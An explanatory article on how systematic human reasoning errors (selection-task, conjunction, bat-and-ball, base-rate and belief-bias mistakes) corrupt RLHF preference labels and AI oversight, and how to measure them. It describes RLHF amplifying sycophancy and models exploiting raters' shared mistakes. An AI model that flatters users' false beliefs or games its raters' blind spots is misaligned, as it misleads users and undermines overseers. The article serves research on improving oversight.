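# Designing human feedback and oversight of AI around systematic human reasoning errors

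## Human judgement as a training signal

Companies that build AI systems rely on people, called raters, to judge which outputs are good, either to train a system or to check it afterwards. Raters compare chatbot answers, review model-written code and spot-check work that software has already graded. In some experiments, they read two AI systems arguing opposite sides of a question and decide which is right. Psychologists have long known that people make predictable mistakes on quite simple reasoning tasks, and that on some of these tasks most people make the same mistake. Raters make these mistakes too. Designing feedback and oversight around them means finding out which mistakes a rating task provokes, then choosing raters, questions and corrections to reduce the damage.

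### From a comparison to a reward

The best-known use of raters is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that a learned predictor of human preferences scores highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; revised September 2026) describes three stages. Developers first take a language model that only continues text and fine-tune it on questions paired with good answers, so that it responds to requests. They then collect preference labels, each recording which of two outputs for the same prompt a rater judged better, and use a large set of these labels to fit a reward model, which gives any prompt and output a single score. In the last stage, the language model generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.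 The reward model replaces the raters in this stage and reproduces their mistakes.

The usual way to fit a reward model comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r_A − r_B)), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two outputs, and β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably labels follow differences in quality. If A scores one point higher than B, A has a 50% chance of winning the comparison when β is 0, 73% when β is 1, and 95% when β is 3. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. Lambert omits β from the formula, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. This loses nothing if all the labels share the same β, because the data determine only the product of β and the score gap. The parameter matters when it varies between labels, for instance to discount labels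 expected to be biased.

This formula treats all mistakes as noise. With any positive β, the rater picks the better output more than half the time, and gets closer to guessing as the two outputs get closer in quality. No positive β describes a rater who reliably prefers the worse output. Suppose A is correct and B is wrong, but 70% of the labels favour B. With β at 1, the fitted formula gives A a 30% chance of being preferred, so r_A − r_B = ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85. The reward model therefore scores the wrong output higher, and more labels from the same kind of rater only make that estimate more precise.

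### What human labels still do in 2026

RLHF is now one part of a larger training process. Lambert places it beside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the output, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution or running tests on code. Most of the recent innovation has been in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but it covers only what a program can check. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that even in mathematics and coding, a developer may want to reward style, consistency or the length of the reasoning as well as correctness. For open-ended tasks, developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge uses to score the output one criterion at a time. The reward then depends heavily on how good the judge is.

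AI judges have also taken over much of the comparing, partly because they are cheaper. Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that of an AI label at less than a cent. How well the substitution works depends on the task. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites one comparison in which AI labels did about as well as human ones on summarisation and on helpful and harmless dialogue, and another in which AI judges of harmfulness performed close to chance on red-teaming material (deliberate attempts to draw out bad behaviour).

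People are still involved in the process, but their role has changed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that AI judges need preference annotations for their own training, although in its experiments another model supplies them. People also audit the judges' output. For *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, three AI judges scored each candidate, and two human annotators then independently compared a sample of the resulting pairs. Lambert cites work in which the best results came from sending the hard items to people and the rest to an AI judge. If that practice spreads, the remaining human labels will be concentrated on the items raters are most likely to get wrong.

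The case for human labels rests partly on a rule of thumb in Lambert's book that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise and more bias. He gives no measurement for it, and the book also lists several biases that raters pass on to models, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting and agreement with the user. "Little bias" probably means less bias than AI judges have. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) is more cautious and treats human labels as a noisy target that includes their annotators' biases.

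### Random and systematic error

Pooling many judgements cancels out noise, the random errors that vary from rater to rater, but bias needs a different remedy because most raters make the same systematic error in the same direction.

If five raters judge the same pair independently and each is right 70% of the time, the chance that at least three are right, and so that the majority is right, is 84%. On a misleading pair, where each rater is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right only 16% of the time. Adding raters widens the gap. With twenty-five, the majority is right about 98% of the time on the ordinary pair and about 2% of the time on the misleading one.

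Real batches mix the two kinds of item, and pooling raters' labels then reduces the total number of errors but leaves a larger share that point in one direction. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on nine items in ten and 30% of the time on the tenth, which is a trap. A single rater gets 25% of the batch wrong, and traps account for a little over a quarter of those mistakes. A majority vote of five raters gets only about 14% wrong, but traps account for more than 60% of those mistakes.

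Agreement between raters will not expose the problem. Two independent raters give the same verdict on 58% of pairs whether each is right 70% of the time or 30% of the time. *Aligning Agents via Planning* reports an audit with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of between 0.71 and 0.86, and presents this as confirmation that the labels are reliable. The result does show that the two annotators were applying the same standard, but checking whether that standard was correct requires ground truth. Ground truth is the correct verdict on an output, which is knowable in principle even if the rater cannot see it.

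These calculations also assume that raters err independently on a given item. If raters share a training session or a chat channel, their errors may be correlated, and five of them would then provide less information than five independent raters, even where each is usually right.

### Why training makes a shared error worse

Unlike a mistaken label in a survey, which remains a single error, a mistaken label in RLHF becomes part of the target that an algorithm optimizes. For most outputs, raters' approval matches correctness, so training improves both. But because the algorithm optimizes only for approval, it also produces more of the incorrect outputs that raters approve.

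Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief. In the idealised form of training they analyse, the trained model gives each output with a probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(s·r), where r is the reward and s is the strength of optimisation. (They write β for s, but this β is unrelated to the rationality parameter.) In the pair above, 70% of labels favoured the wrong output and the reward model scored it 0.85 higher. If these are the only two outputs and the untrained model gives the wrong one 20% of the time, training raises that share to 37% when s is 1 and 76% when s is 3. When s is 5, the share is about 95%, well above the 70% of labels that favoured the wrong output.

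In general, training makes a bad behaviour more common exactly when, among the untrained model's outputs, those that show the behaviour have a higher average value of e^(s·r) than the rest, where r is the reward and s is the strength of optimisation. Under weak optimisation, this means that the bad outputs have the higher average reward. A few bad outputs with extremely high rewards can be enough under strong optimisation, even if the average bad output scores poorly. If the untrained model almost never produces the error, training has very little to amplify.

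Shapira and colleagues then looked for the condition in practice. They took factual questions in which the user stated a wrong belief, generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. In a second test, they had a model produce several answers and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the average reward was higher for agreement and fell on the others.

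So on most of the prompts, truthful answers earned higher rewards, and more optimisation helped. The experiment also starts from finished reward models and does not examine the raters whose judgements trained them. To link the bias to raters, Shapira and colleagues rely on Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that answers matching a user's beliefs are more likely to win comparisons even after controlling for truthfulness. Raters may like an answer that feels supportive, or they may share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that if shared misconceptions matter much, the bias should be strongest where the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

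Developers watch for over-optimisation, in which training has gone too far and the reward keeps rising while real quality falls. Lambert describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which researchers split the preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained against one and tracked the score from the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. This is a good test for the quirks of a particular reward model, but a much weaker one for an error that the raters share, because that error is present in both halves of the data.

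### Errors and disagreements

A label can be mistaken only if the question has a correct answer. When two raters disagree about whether a joke is offensive, perhaps neither is wrong. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles a rater might have. In the extension model, raters stand in for the system's designers and should judge as the designers would. In the evidence model, they supply information the designers lack, either about facts or about what a community believes. In the authority model, their verdict counts because they are a representative sample of the public, somewhat as a legislature's vote counts.

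The choice affects nearly every practical decision:

| Role of the labels | Whom to choose | How to check | How to pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Designers' own "gold" labels; agreement between raters | Majority verdict |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement between raters | Majority verdict |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Keep the percentages |
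| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither gold labels nor agreement | A question of fairness; majority rule is the usual start |

Published projects differ on this, often without comment. The OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they chose raters partly for agreeing with their judgements, an approach that counts as extension. Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and hoped for the wisdom of the crowd, which Coyne classes as evidence.

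What counts as a rater's error depends on the rater's role. A rater who gives evidence about facts errs by getting the facts wrong. When the role is to extend the designers' judgement, any departure from that judgement is an error, even where the designers are wrong. If the designers make the same reasoning error as the raters, their gold labels will mark the raters' wrong answers as correct. On the authority model, raters can hardly err except through slips such as misreading the question. Coyne defends majority verdicts on factual matters using Condorcet's jury theorem, the general form of the five-rater calculation, but this defence holds only where raters are right more often than not.

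The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes the problem of systematic human error in its research agenda *Cognitive Science*. The agenda assumes that a model produces text, code or actions whose quality is knowable in theory, even if nobody can judge it immediately. One or more raters express preferences about these outputs and may state how confident they are. The model knows more about the task than the raters and any AI systems that help them. Developers then use the raters' judgements to align the model, and the question is how to design this process so that the model's outputs are good. The agenda gives the example of a model writing code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Errors that reviewers miss are more serious when such a model does research that others build on, because they can accumulate.

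The assumption suits code, arithmetic and drug dosages. It fits less well with "moral blind spots", which AISI lists as a source of error, because people who disagree about morals will also disagree about who has the blind spot. It does not cover an assistant's tone, which Coyne assigns to the designers, or whether the assistant should take a side in a political dispute, which Coyne assigns to the public.

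Many rating tasks combine several judgements in one question. "Which answer is more helpful?" covers correctness, coherence and length, and Coyne recommends splitting such judgements into separate dimensions, each with its own raters and checks. This costs more, but when a rater prefers the friendlier of two answers even though it contains a false statement, a single label cannot show whether the rater missed the falsehood or noticed it and cared more about the tone.

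## Identify the reasoning errors a rating task invites

When a rating question has a correct answer, a designer can often predict which wrong answers will be most tempting. Five short problems from psychology resemble tasks that raters do: testing a general claim, choosing between a plain answer and a detailed one, accepting a figure, interpreting a warning and following an argument. The wrong answer usually feels right, so the problems are worth trying before reading the solutions.

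These puzzles became famous because people fail them, so a 70% failure rate on one does not mean that raters get 70% of similar items wrong. Many of the participants were also students with little reason to try hard. The puzzles are better evidence about the direction of a mistake, which determines whether pooling several raters will remove it.

### Checking only the cases a claim mentions

Four cards lie on a table. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show D, F, 7 and 5. Someone claims that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 7 on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether this is true of the four?

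The answer is D and 5. Only a D with a number other than 7 can break the rule. The D card might have the wrong number on its back, and the 5 might have a D. The F card cannot break the rule whatever its number, and neither can the 7, because the rule allows other letters to have a 7. Most people choose either D alone or D and 7.

The psychologist Peter Wason devised this task in the 1960s. The version above comes from *The Wason selection test*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. In the first four studies, 46% of participants chose the equivalent of D and 7, 33% chose D alone, and 4% chose the correct pair. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments and sorted them by the kind of rule. Abstract rules are about letters and numbers, everyday rules are about familiar facts such as how someone travels to a city, and duty rules are about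 what people must or may not do.

| Cards chosen (or their equivalents) | Abstract rule | Everyday rule | Duty rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 36% | 23% | 13% |
| D and 7 | 39% | 37% | 19% |
| D, 7 and 5 | 5% | 11% | 4% |
| D and 5 (correct) | 19% | 29% | 64% |

These percentages leave out everyone who made a selection not in the table, so they overstate success. In one experiment that Ragni and colleagues use as an example, 20 of 351 participants chose the correct pair. That is 9% of those who made one of the four selections in the table, but 6% of all participants. *The Abstract Selection Task*, by Klauer, Stahl and Erdfelder, puts the typical success rate on abstract rules below 10%.

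The errors people make on the task are probably best explained by matching bias, the tendency to choose the cards that the rule mentions. When the rule is changed to "if there is an A, then there is not a 3", people still tend to choose A and 3, which are now correct because an A with a 3 would break the rule. Writers often attribute the errors to confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes, but participants have no prior belief about the cards. Klauer and colleagues treat matching bias as one factor among several, since some participants clearly do reason about the rule, and those who solve the abstract version are among the highest scorers on tests of general ability.

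The content of the cards can greatly change how many people solve the task. Suppose the cards describe drinkers at a party, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be at least 21. The visible sides show beer, Diet Coke, 23 and 19. The logic is the same, but almost everyone sees that the beer drinker and the 19-year-old need checking. In the teaching experience described in the Language Log post, about a third of a class of roughly 100 students solved the version with letters and numbers, some of them perhaps because they had read ahead, while every student in the teacher's classes solved the drinking version.

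Familiarity alone does not explain this, because success on everyday rules is only ten percentage points higher than on abstract ones. Duty rules also change the task, because participants take the rule as given and look for a person who may be breaking it, instead of deciding whether the rule is true. A rater who checks outputs against a privacy policy has this easier task, while a rater who decides whether a model's general claim is true has one closer to the abstract version.

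Some critics think the usual answer follows from a reasonable reading of "if". In conversation, "if you finish your homework, you can watch television" normally implies that without the homework there will be no television. People who read the card rule in both directions have a good reason to turn over the 7. On that reading, however, they should also turn over the F and the 5, so leaving the 5 is still an error. Only about 6% of participants across all versions turn over all four cards.

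Another defence is that people choose the evidence they expect to be most informative. To find out whether a food causes a rare rash, it is quicker to ask people with the rash what they ate than to question everybody without it, which corresponds to turning over the 7. This is sensible in a large population, but the card question concerns only four cards. Klauer and colleagues note that recent versions of this theory assume that people decide about each card separately. Ragni and colleagues tested that assumption by simulating each experiment 10,000 times with independent choices. The real selections were more predictable than the simulated ones, so people seem to choose cards in combination.

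The wording of a question can also make sound reasoning look like an error. A reader's comment under the Language Log post recalls an MIT psychology class in which more than 90% of the students chose every card except the 7. The lecturer had forgotten to mention that each card had a letter on one side and a number on the other. Without that information, the F might have a D on its back, so the students were right. This is only an anecdote, but designers who see an unexpected consensus among raters should reread the instructions before blaming the raters.

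The error might arise when a reviewer checks a model's claim that the billing software it wrote gives every customer over 65 a discount. Given a list of orders, the reviewer may look up the discounted ones and find many customers over 65, but no discounted order can refute the claim. An undiscounted order would refute it if the customer turned out to be 70. This parallel is an inference from the card experiments, whose participants were not reviewing AI outputs. The matching results suggest checking whether the model's own wording directs the reviewer to cases that cannot count against its claim.

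### Preferring the more detailed answer

Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She has a degree in philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear protests. Is it more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement?

A woman who fits the description is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If 5% of women who fit the description are bank tellers and 90% of those are active feminists, the probability is 5% for bank teller and 4.5% for feminist bank teller. P(A and B) can never exceed P(A), and judging the combination more probable is called the conjunction fallacy.

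In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) put the choice to 142 students, and 85% picked the feminist bank teller. They attribute this to the representativeness heuristic, a shortcut in which people judge resemblance instead of probability. They asked another 88 students to rank statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group. Again, 85% placed "active feminist" first, "feminist bank teller" second and "bank teller" last. Adding a detail that suits Linda increases the resemblance but lowers the probability. Training in statistics did not reliably prevent the error. The participants in the main study included doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability, and the combination still received the higher average ranking in every comparison.

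Later results vary widely. In *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) repeated the two-way choice with students in California, and 58% chose wrongly. This fell to 33% when students were offered $4 for the correct answer, and to 36% when the word "single" was deleted from the description, without any payment. In *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, Marshall and Meins (2026) found the error in 37% of psychology students in one study and 67% in another at the same university, and could not explain the difference. Their participants rated each statement from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as wrong if the combination scored higher than at least one of its parts. Random ratings would be wrong about two times in three, so these figures are not directly comparable with the share who choose wrongly between two statements.

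Charness and colleagues concluded that the fallacy is of no serious concern for economics, but one error in three among paid participants would still matter to someone collecting preference labels. When students in their experiment discussed the problem in threes before each answered, 26% were wrong without payment and 10% with it. If three unpaid students who were each wrong 58% of the time had voted separately, without discussion, the majority would have been wrong about 62% of the time. Discussion helped here because some students could explain the correct answer to others, but it also made answers within a group more alike, so their labels would no longer count as independent.

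As with "if", critics have argued that participants understand the words differently from the experimenter. Next to "bank teller and feminist", the statement "bank teller" may suggest a bank teller who is not a feminist. On that reading, either statement may be more probable. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, reproduces a reply based on another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, in which each person saw only one of the two statements among a list of others and so could not have inferred "not a feminist" from the contrast. Participants still ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable, with an average rank of 3.3 compared with 4.4 for the bank teller, where 1 is the most probable.

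Marshall and Meins provide further evidence that misread wording does not explain all of the errors. They described a game in which a single player has a 25% chance of drawing the winning colour. A two-player team wins only if both members draw it, and their chances are 25% and 75%, so the team wins 19% of the time. Yet 60% of the adults in the first study and 72% in the third rated the team as more likely to win. The game has no character description to misread, and "both" is hard to misunderstand, although the one player with good odds may still influence people. Misreading probably accounts for some of the errors on the Linda problem, especially since asking how many people out of 100 fit each description makes the fallacy much rarer.

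Raters face a version of the Linda problem when they choose between a plain claim and the same claim with added detail. For example, one answer might attribute a program's crash to a memory leak, and another to a memory leak in the image cache, triggered by opening large files. The second diagnosis can be right only if the first is, so a rater asked which is more likely to be true should choose the first, but one asked which is more useful can fairly prefer the second. The preference for long answers that Lambert lists among rater biases is consistent with the Linda error but doesn't confirm it, since raters may also prefer long answers because they are more complete or seem to have taken more work. It is therefore still an inference that raters make this error, and a test would have to ask about truth separately from usefulness.

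### Accepting the first plausible figure

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together. The bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

If the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1, so 2x + 1 = 1.10 and x is 5 cents. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents. Adding up the prices is enough to show that this is wrong, because a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20.

The bat-and-ball problem is the best-known item of the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test, which the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005. His paper reports scores only for the whole test, as *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* points out, so it gives no error rate for this problem. *Cognitive Reflection Test* (Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei, 2015) collected 118 studies with 44,558 participants from 21 countries, of whom about 32% answered the problem correctly. Later experiments have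 found lower rates. In one, only 13% of the control group answered correctly, compared with 23% of those warned that many people miss the problem.

The usual explanation is that people solve an easier problem. As *The Bat-and-Ball Problem* describes, they treat "$1 more than the ball" as if it were "$1", and correctly subtract $1 from $1.10. Carelessness is only part of the cause, because some people also lack the numerical skill to set up the right sum once they suspect something is wrong. Payment does not seem to help, since Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that it had no effect on test performance, whereas Charness and colleagues found that it had a large effect on the Linda problem. Brañas-Garza and colleagues also found that people did worse when they took the test at the end of an experiment, which is a reason to examine raters' late-session work separately.

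A rater usually judges a figure that someone else has produced. Suppose a chatbot says that a share price returns to where it started after rising by 50% and then falling by 50%. A price of $100 would actually rise to $150 and then fall to $75. A rater who made the same first guess as the chatbot will see no reason to do the calculation. If another chatbot gives the correct figure, that answer may look wrong, and a majority of raters may prefer the incorrect one. The experiments asked people to produce an answer, so applying their results to reviewing is an inference. Reviewing might be easier, because checking a figure takes less skill than finding one, or harder, because the figure on the screen reinforces the rater's own guess.

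Tasks invite this error when a tempting wrong figure is close enough to look right but a simple check would expose it. Designers can look for such items by quickly solving a sample themselves, writing down the first answer that comes to mind, and then working out the correct one.

### Ignoring how rare a fault is

A disease affects one person in 1,000. A test for it detects every real case but also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. A person tests positive, and you know nothing else about them. How likely are they to have the disease?

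Of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive. About 50 of the other 999 also test positive. So the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is about 1 in 51, or 2%. Most people find the problem easier when they count people like this instead of combining percentages.

In *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals a version of this question. Eleven answered correctly, while 27 answered 95%. In *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*, Manrai and colleagues (2014) repeated it with 61 doctors and students, of whom 14 answered correctly and 27 answered 95%. Participants in both studies worked with test results, so this kind of problem was familiar to them.

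The error is base-rate neglect. The base rate is how common something is before one looks at the evidence about a particular case. Tversky and Kahneman link this error to judgement by resemblance, as they do the Linda problem. In a typical example from Marshall and Meins, people hear about a man who has unusual tastes, several tattoos and a wife who is a performer, and judge him more likely to be a trapeze artist than a lawyer. The description resembles a trapeze artist, but far more men are lawyers. On the medical question, people may instead confuse the share of healthy people who test positive with the share of positive results that come from healthy people.

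Vocabulary may explain part of that confusion. The original question used the phrase "false positive rate", and a reader could take a rate of 5% to mean that 5% of positive results are false, which would make 95% the right answer. A designer who tells raters how accurate a detection tool is should therefore state what the percentage is a percentage of.

An automatic checker might flag 90% of code containing a security fault and 10% of sound code. If one output in 100 has such a fault, then in 1,000 outputs the checker would flag 9 of the 10 faulty ones and 99 of the 990 sound ones. Only 9 of the 108 flagged outputs, about 8%, would be faulty. A reviewer who hears that the checker catches 90% of faults may expect each flag to be right, and then read sound code as suspicious. If half of all outputs were faulty, 90% of flags would be correct and the reviewer's expectation would be justified.

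The medical results make it plausible that reviewers make this mistake, but do not establish how often. Reviewers who find out whether each flag was right may learn to distrust the checker without doing the calculation. Without that feedback, they cannot allow for rarity unless the designer gives them an estimate of it.

### Passing a bad argument for a true conclusion

Assume that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. Does it follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes?

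The conclusion does not follow from the two premises, which show only that some cigarettes, the cheap ones, are not addictive. If the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, both premises could still be true, but the conclusion would be false. The conclusion seems acceptable because people already know, independently of the argument, that many addictive things are not cigarettes.

An argument like this, with two premises and a conclusion about how groups overlap, is called a syllogism. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" keeps the form but makes the conclusion unbelievable. The argument is now that no cigarettes are cheap and some addictive things are cheap, so some cigarettes are not addictive. It is just as invalid as the original, but far fewer people accept it.

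Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, measured this belief bias with syllogisms like these. Participants accepted 71% of the invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable and 10% when it was unbelievable. The figures for valid arguments were 89% and 56%. Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect With ROCs*, also found that people accept believable conclusions more readily.

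Researchers disagree about why an argument's validity affects people's judgments less when its conclusion is believable. Evans and colleagues found that validity raised acceptance by 46 percentage points for unbelievable conclusions but by only 18 for believable ones. One explanation is that people examine an argument closely only if they dislike its conclusion. Dube and colleagues argue that the gap is misleading, because acceptance of believable conclusions is already so high that it has little room to rise. In their account, belief makes people readier to answer "valid" but doesn't change their ability to tell good arguments from bad ones. If the first explanation is right, raters skim arguments whose conclusions they like, whereas if Dube and colleagues are right, raters may read those arguments as well as any others but hold them to a lower standard.

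What a rater already believes about a conclusion is often useful evidence. If the conclusion is certainly false, then a premise is false or a step is invalid, so it is sensible to look for the fault. If a rater only has to decide whether the final answer is true, using background knowledge is part of the job. Letting belief influence the rating becomes an error when the rater is supposed to judge the reasoning itself, for example by marking each step of a mathematical solution whose final answer is known to be correct.

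The opposite mistake, rejecting a valid argument because its conclusion seems unbelievable, may matter more when a system knows more than its raters. Participants in the study by Evans and colleagues rejected 44% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. A capable system will sometimes be right about something that surprises the rater, and a rater who makes this mistake teaches the system to avoid surprising truths. The study used short syllogisms, so extending its result to raters reading a model's reasoning is an inference. Giving raters a mix of good and bad arguments, with expected and unexpected conclusions in each group, would show whether a particular task invites the bias.

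### Memory and time

All five problems fit on a few lines, but raters often have to judge several pages of text or hundreds of lines of code, where they can miss an error they would notice in a shorter output. One reason is that working memory, which holds information while people use it, is small. Cowan (2001), in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, estimates that it holds about four separate items. An item can be large if the person recognises it as a unit, as a programmer might recognise a standard loop, so people who know the subject can hold more information at once, though still a limited amount.

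Contradictions are especially demanding on a rater's memory because they involve at least two places in the text. An answer that makes 10 claims contains 45 pairs that might conflict, and one that makes 40 contains 780. The claims in most pairs are unrelated, but the rater has to notice the few that are related, perhaps after reading several pages between them. Long answers also take time to read. At around 240 words a minute, an ordinary silent reading speed, reading a 3,000-word answer once takes more than 12 minutes, without any checking. A rater who is given five minutes must judge only part of the answer or judge the whole by its general appearance.

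Experiments with syllogisms suggest that time pressure and memory load strengthen the errors already described. Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005), in *Rapid Responding Increases Belief Bias*, gave people ten seconds to judge each argument and found that they relied more on whether they believed the conclusion and less on logic. De Neys (2006), in *Dual Processing in Reasoning*, had people remember a pattern of dots while they reasoned. This hurt their performance when logic and belief conflicted, but not when they agreed. A hurried rater may therefore do well on ordinary items and badly on misleading ones, and their average accuracy across both would hide most of the loss in accuracy on the misleading items.

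These experiments used short arguments and an artificial burden, so we can't tell from them how large the effect would be for someone reading a long report. Still, a task is at risk if the rater must compare distant parts of an output, keep several conditions in mind at once, or finish before they can read it all.

### Why the quick answer wins

The best-known general explanation for these errors is dual-process theory, which distinguishes two kinds of thinking. Marshall and Meins describe Type 1 thinking as almost instantaneous and based on what a person already knows, and Type 2 thinking as slow, deliberate and able to apply rules of logic or probability. In his Nobel lecture, Kahneman placed intuition somewhere between automatic perception and deliberate reasoning. Type 1 thinking produces "10 cents", the feminist bank teller and the believable conclusion. Type 2 thinking could correct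 each of them, but it takes effort, and people often accept the first answer without it.

Getting people to slow down does not seem to remove most of the errors, which suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Marshall and Meins tried to slow 76 students down by asking them to think aloud. The average number of errors fell from 2.1 to 1.8 on three problems like Linda and hardly changed on four games of chance. Everyone did the silent version first, and the problems about people differed between the two versions, so even the small improvement may have come from practice or from easier problems. On the bat-and-ball problem, 77% of participants still answered wrongly after the warning that was meant to make them check. In 59 experiments on that problem, with more than 72,000 participants, many people kept their first answer even when they were shown simple arithmetic that contradicted it.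 Some apparently use deliberate thinking to defend an intuition instead of testing it.

People can also reach the correct answer quickly, without first making a mistake and then correcting it. In *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) asked people to answer the bat-and-ball problem under time pressure, then let them reconsider. Many of those who finished with the correct answer had already given it under pressure. The right answer was intuitive for them, probably because they had enough practice with similar sums. Speed alone is therefore a poor sign of a bad label.

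People who answer wrongly often seem to sense that something is off. De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013), in *Bats, Balls, and Substitution Sensitivity*, compared the standard bat-and-ball problem with an easy version that states the price of the more expensive item, so subtraction gives the correct answer. People who fell for the standard problem were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the easy version. *The Bat-and-Ball Problem* also uses confidence and response times to argue that people are partly aware of the error, and reports that the time they spend reasoning is related to how confident they are afterwards.

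This suggests that a rater's confidence rating could contain information that the label does not. A rater who prefers the wrong answer may still report slightly less certainty than usual, even if that certainty remains high. A fixed cut-off such as "review everything below 70% confidence" could easily miss the drop. De Neys and colleagues compared two versions of a problem, so it would be closer to their method to compare a rater's confidence on a suspect item with the same rater's confidence on a similar item that contains no trap. Whether the difference is large enough to be useful in real labels depends on the rating task and on whether raters report their doubts honestly when they know someone is assessing their work.

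## Measure how often raters make them

A designer who can predict an error still has to measure how often raters make it, using the people and the interface that will produce the real labels. Published rates are little help, because the share of people who choose wrongly on the Linda problem runs from a third to 85%, depending on the participants, the wording and the pay. Measuring the rate requires mixing items with known correct verdicts into ordinary work so that raters can't pick them out.

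### Known answers in matched pairs

A single known-answer item can show that a rater was wrong, but not why. The rater may have fallen for a trap, may not know the subject, or may not have read the item. Matched pairs help separate these causes. The two items are as alike as possible, except that the tempting answer is right in one and wrong in the other.

The automatic code checker from the section on base rates provides a good pair of test items. In both, a model claims that a flagged file is probably faulty. The claim is right in the first item, the control, where half of all files are faulty, and wrong in the second, the trap, where only one in 100 is. If raters judge the first item correctly 90% of the time and the second 35% of the time, carelessness or general difficulty with percentages would not explain the gap well, since either would lower both scores. The control also helps identify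 raters who distrust everything, who would do very well on a test made up only of traps.

With 100 ratings of each kind, that 55-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points. Each type of error also needs several pairs, because the result from a single pair may be due to its particular wording.

Such items are expensive to write for specialised work. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides ready-made ones in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban. Each question comes with long solutions that experts have confirmed as correct or marked as flawed, usually with a note on the error. Recchia and colleagues score a reviewer's verdict separately from the explanation, because a reviewer can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. A clinician working alone identified the actual error in only 34% of 160 flawed solutions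 to medical questions.

One of the programming tests comes close to measuring belief bias. Reviewers read an argument about whether some code was correct and had to say what was wrong with the argument. Human experts identified the flaw in 60% of the faulty arguments, compared with 26% in a set of arguments that reached the right verdict about the code for the wrong reason. Belief bias would produce this pattern, but so would subtler errors in that set, and Recchia and colleagues note that the experts often disagreed with one another on these items.

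Many of the flaws in the collection are deliberate, so they may differ from the mistakes a designer's own model makes. Raters might also find public items online. A designer can add to the collection real outputs whose correctness became clear later, such as code that failed in use.

### Repeated items and reversed order

Showing a rater the same item twice measures random error. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether preference labels reflect real preferences, recommends repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings and 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In its example, five raters label 2,000 items each at 50 cents a label, and repeating 5% adds $250 to the $5,000 bill. A rater who labels only 100 items would see just five to eight repeats at the recommended rate, which is below the minimum of 15.

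Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of a rater's consistency. If a rater answers 16 of them the same way both times, the true rate could plausibly lie between 58% and 92%. That is precise enough to catch people who answer almost at random, but not to rank the others. Repeats also don't reveal systematic errors, because a rater who falls for a trap will probably fall for it again and so look consistent.

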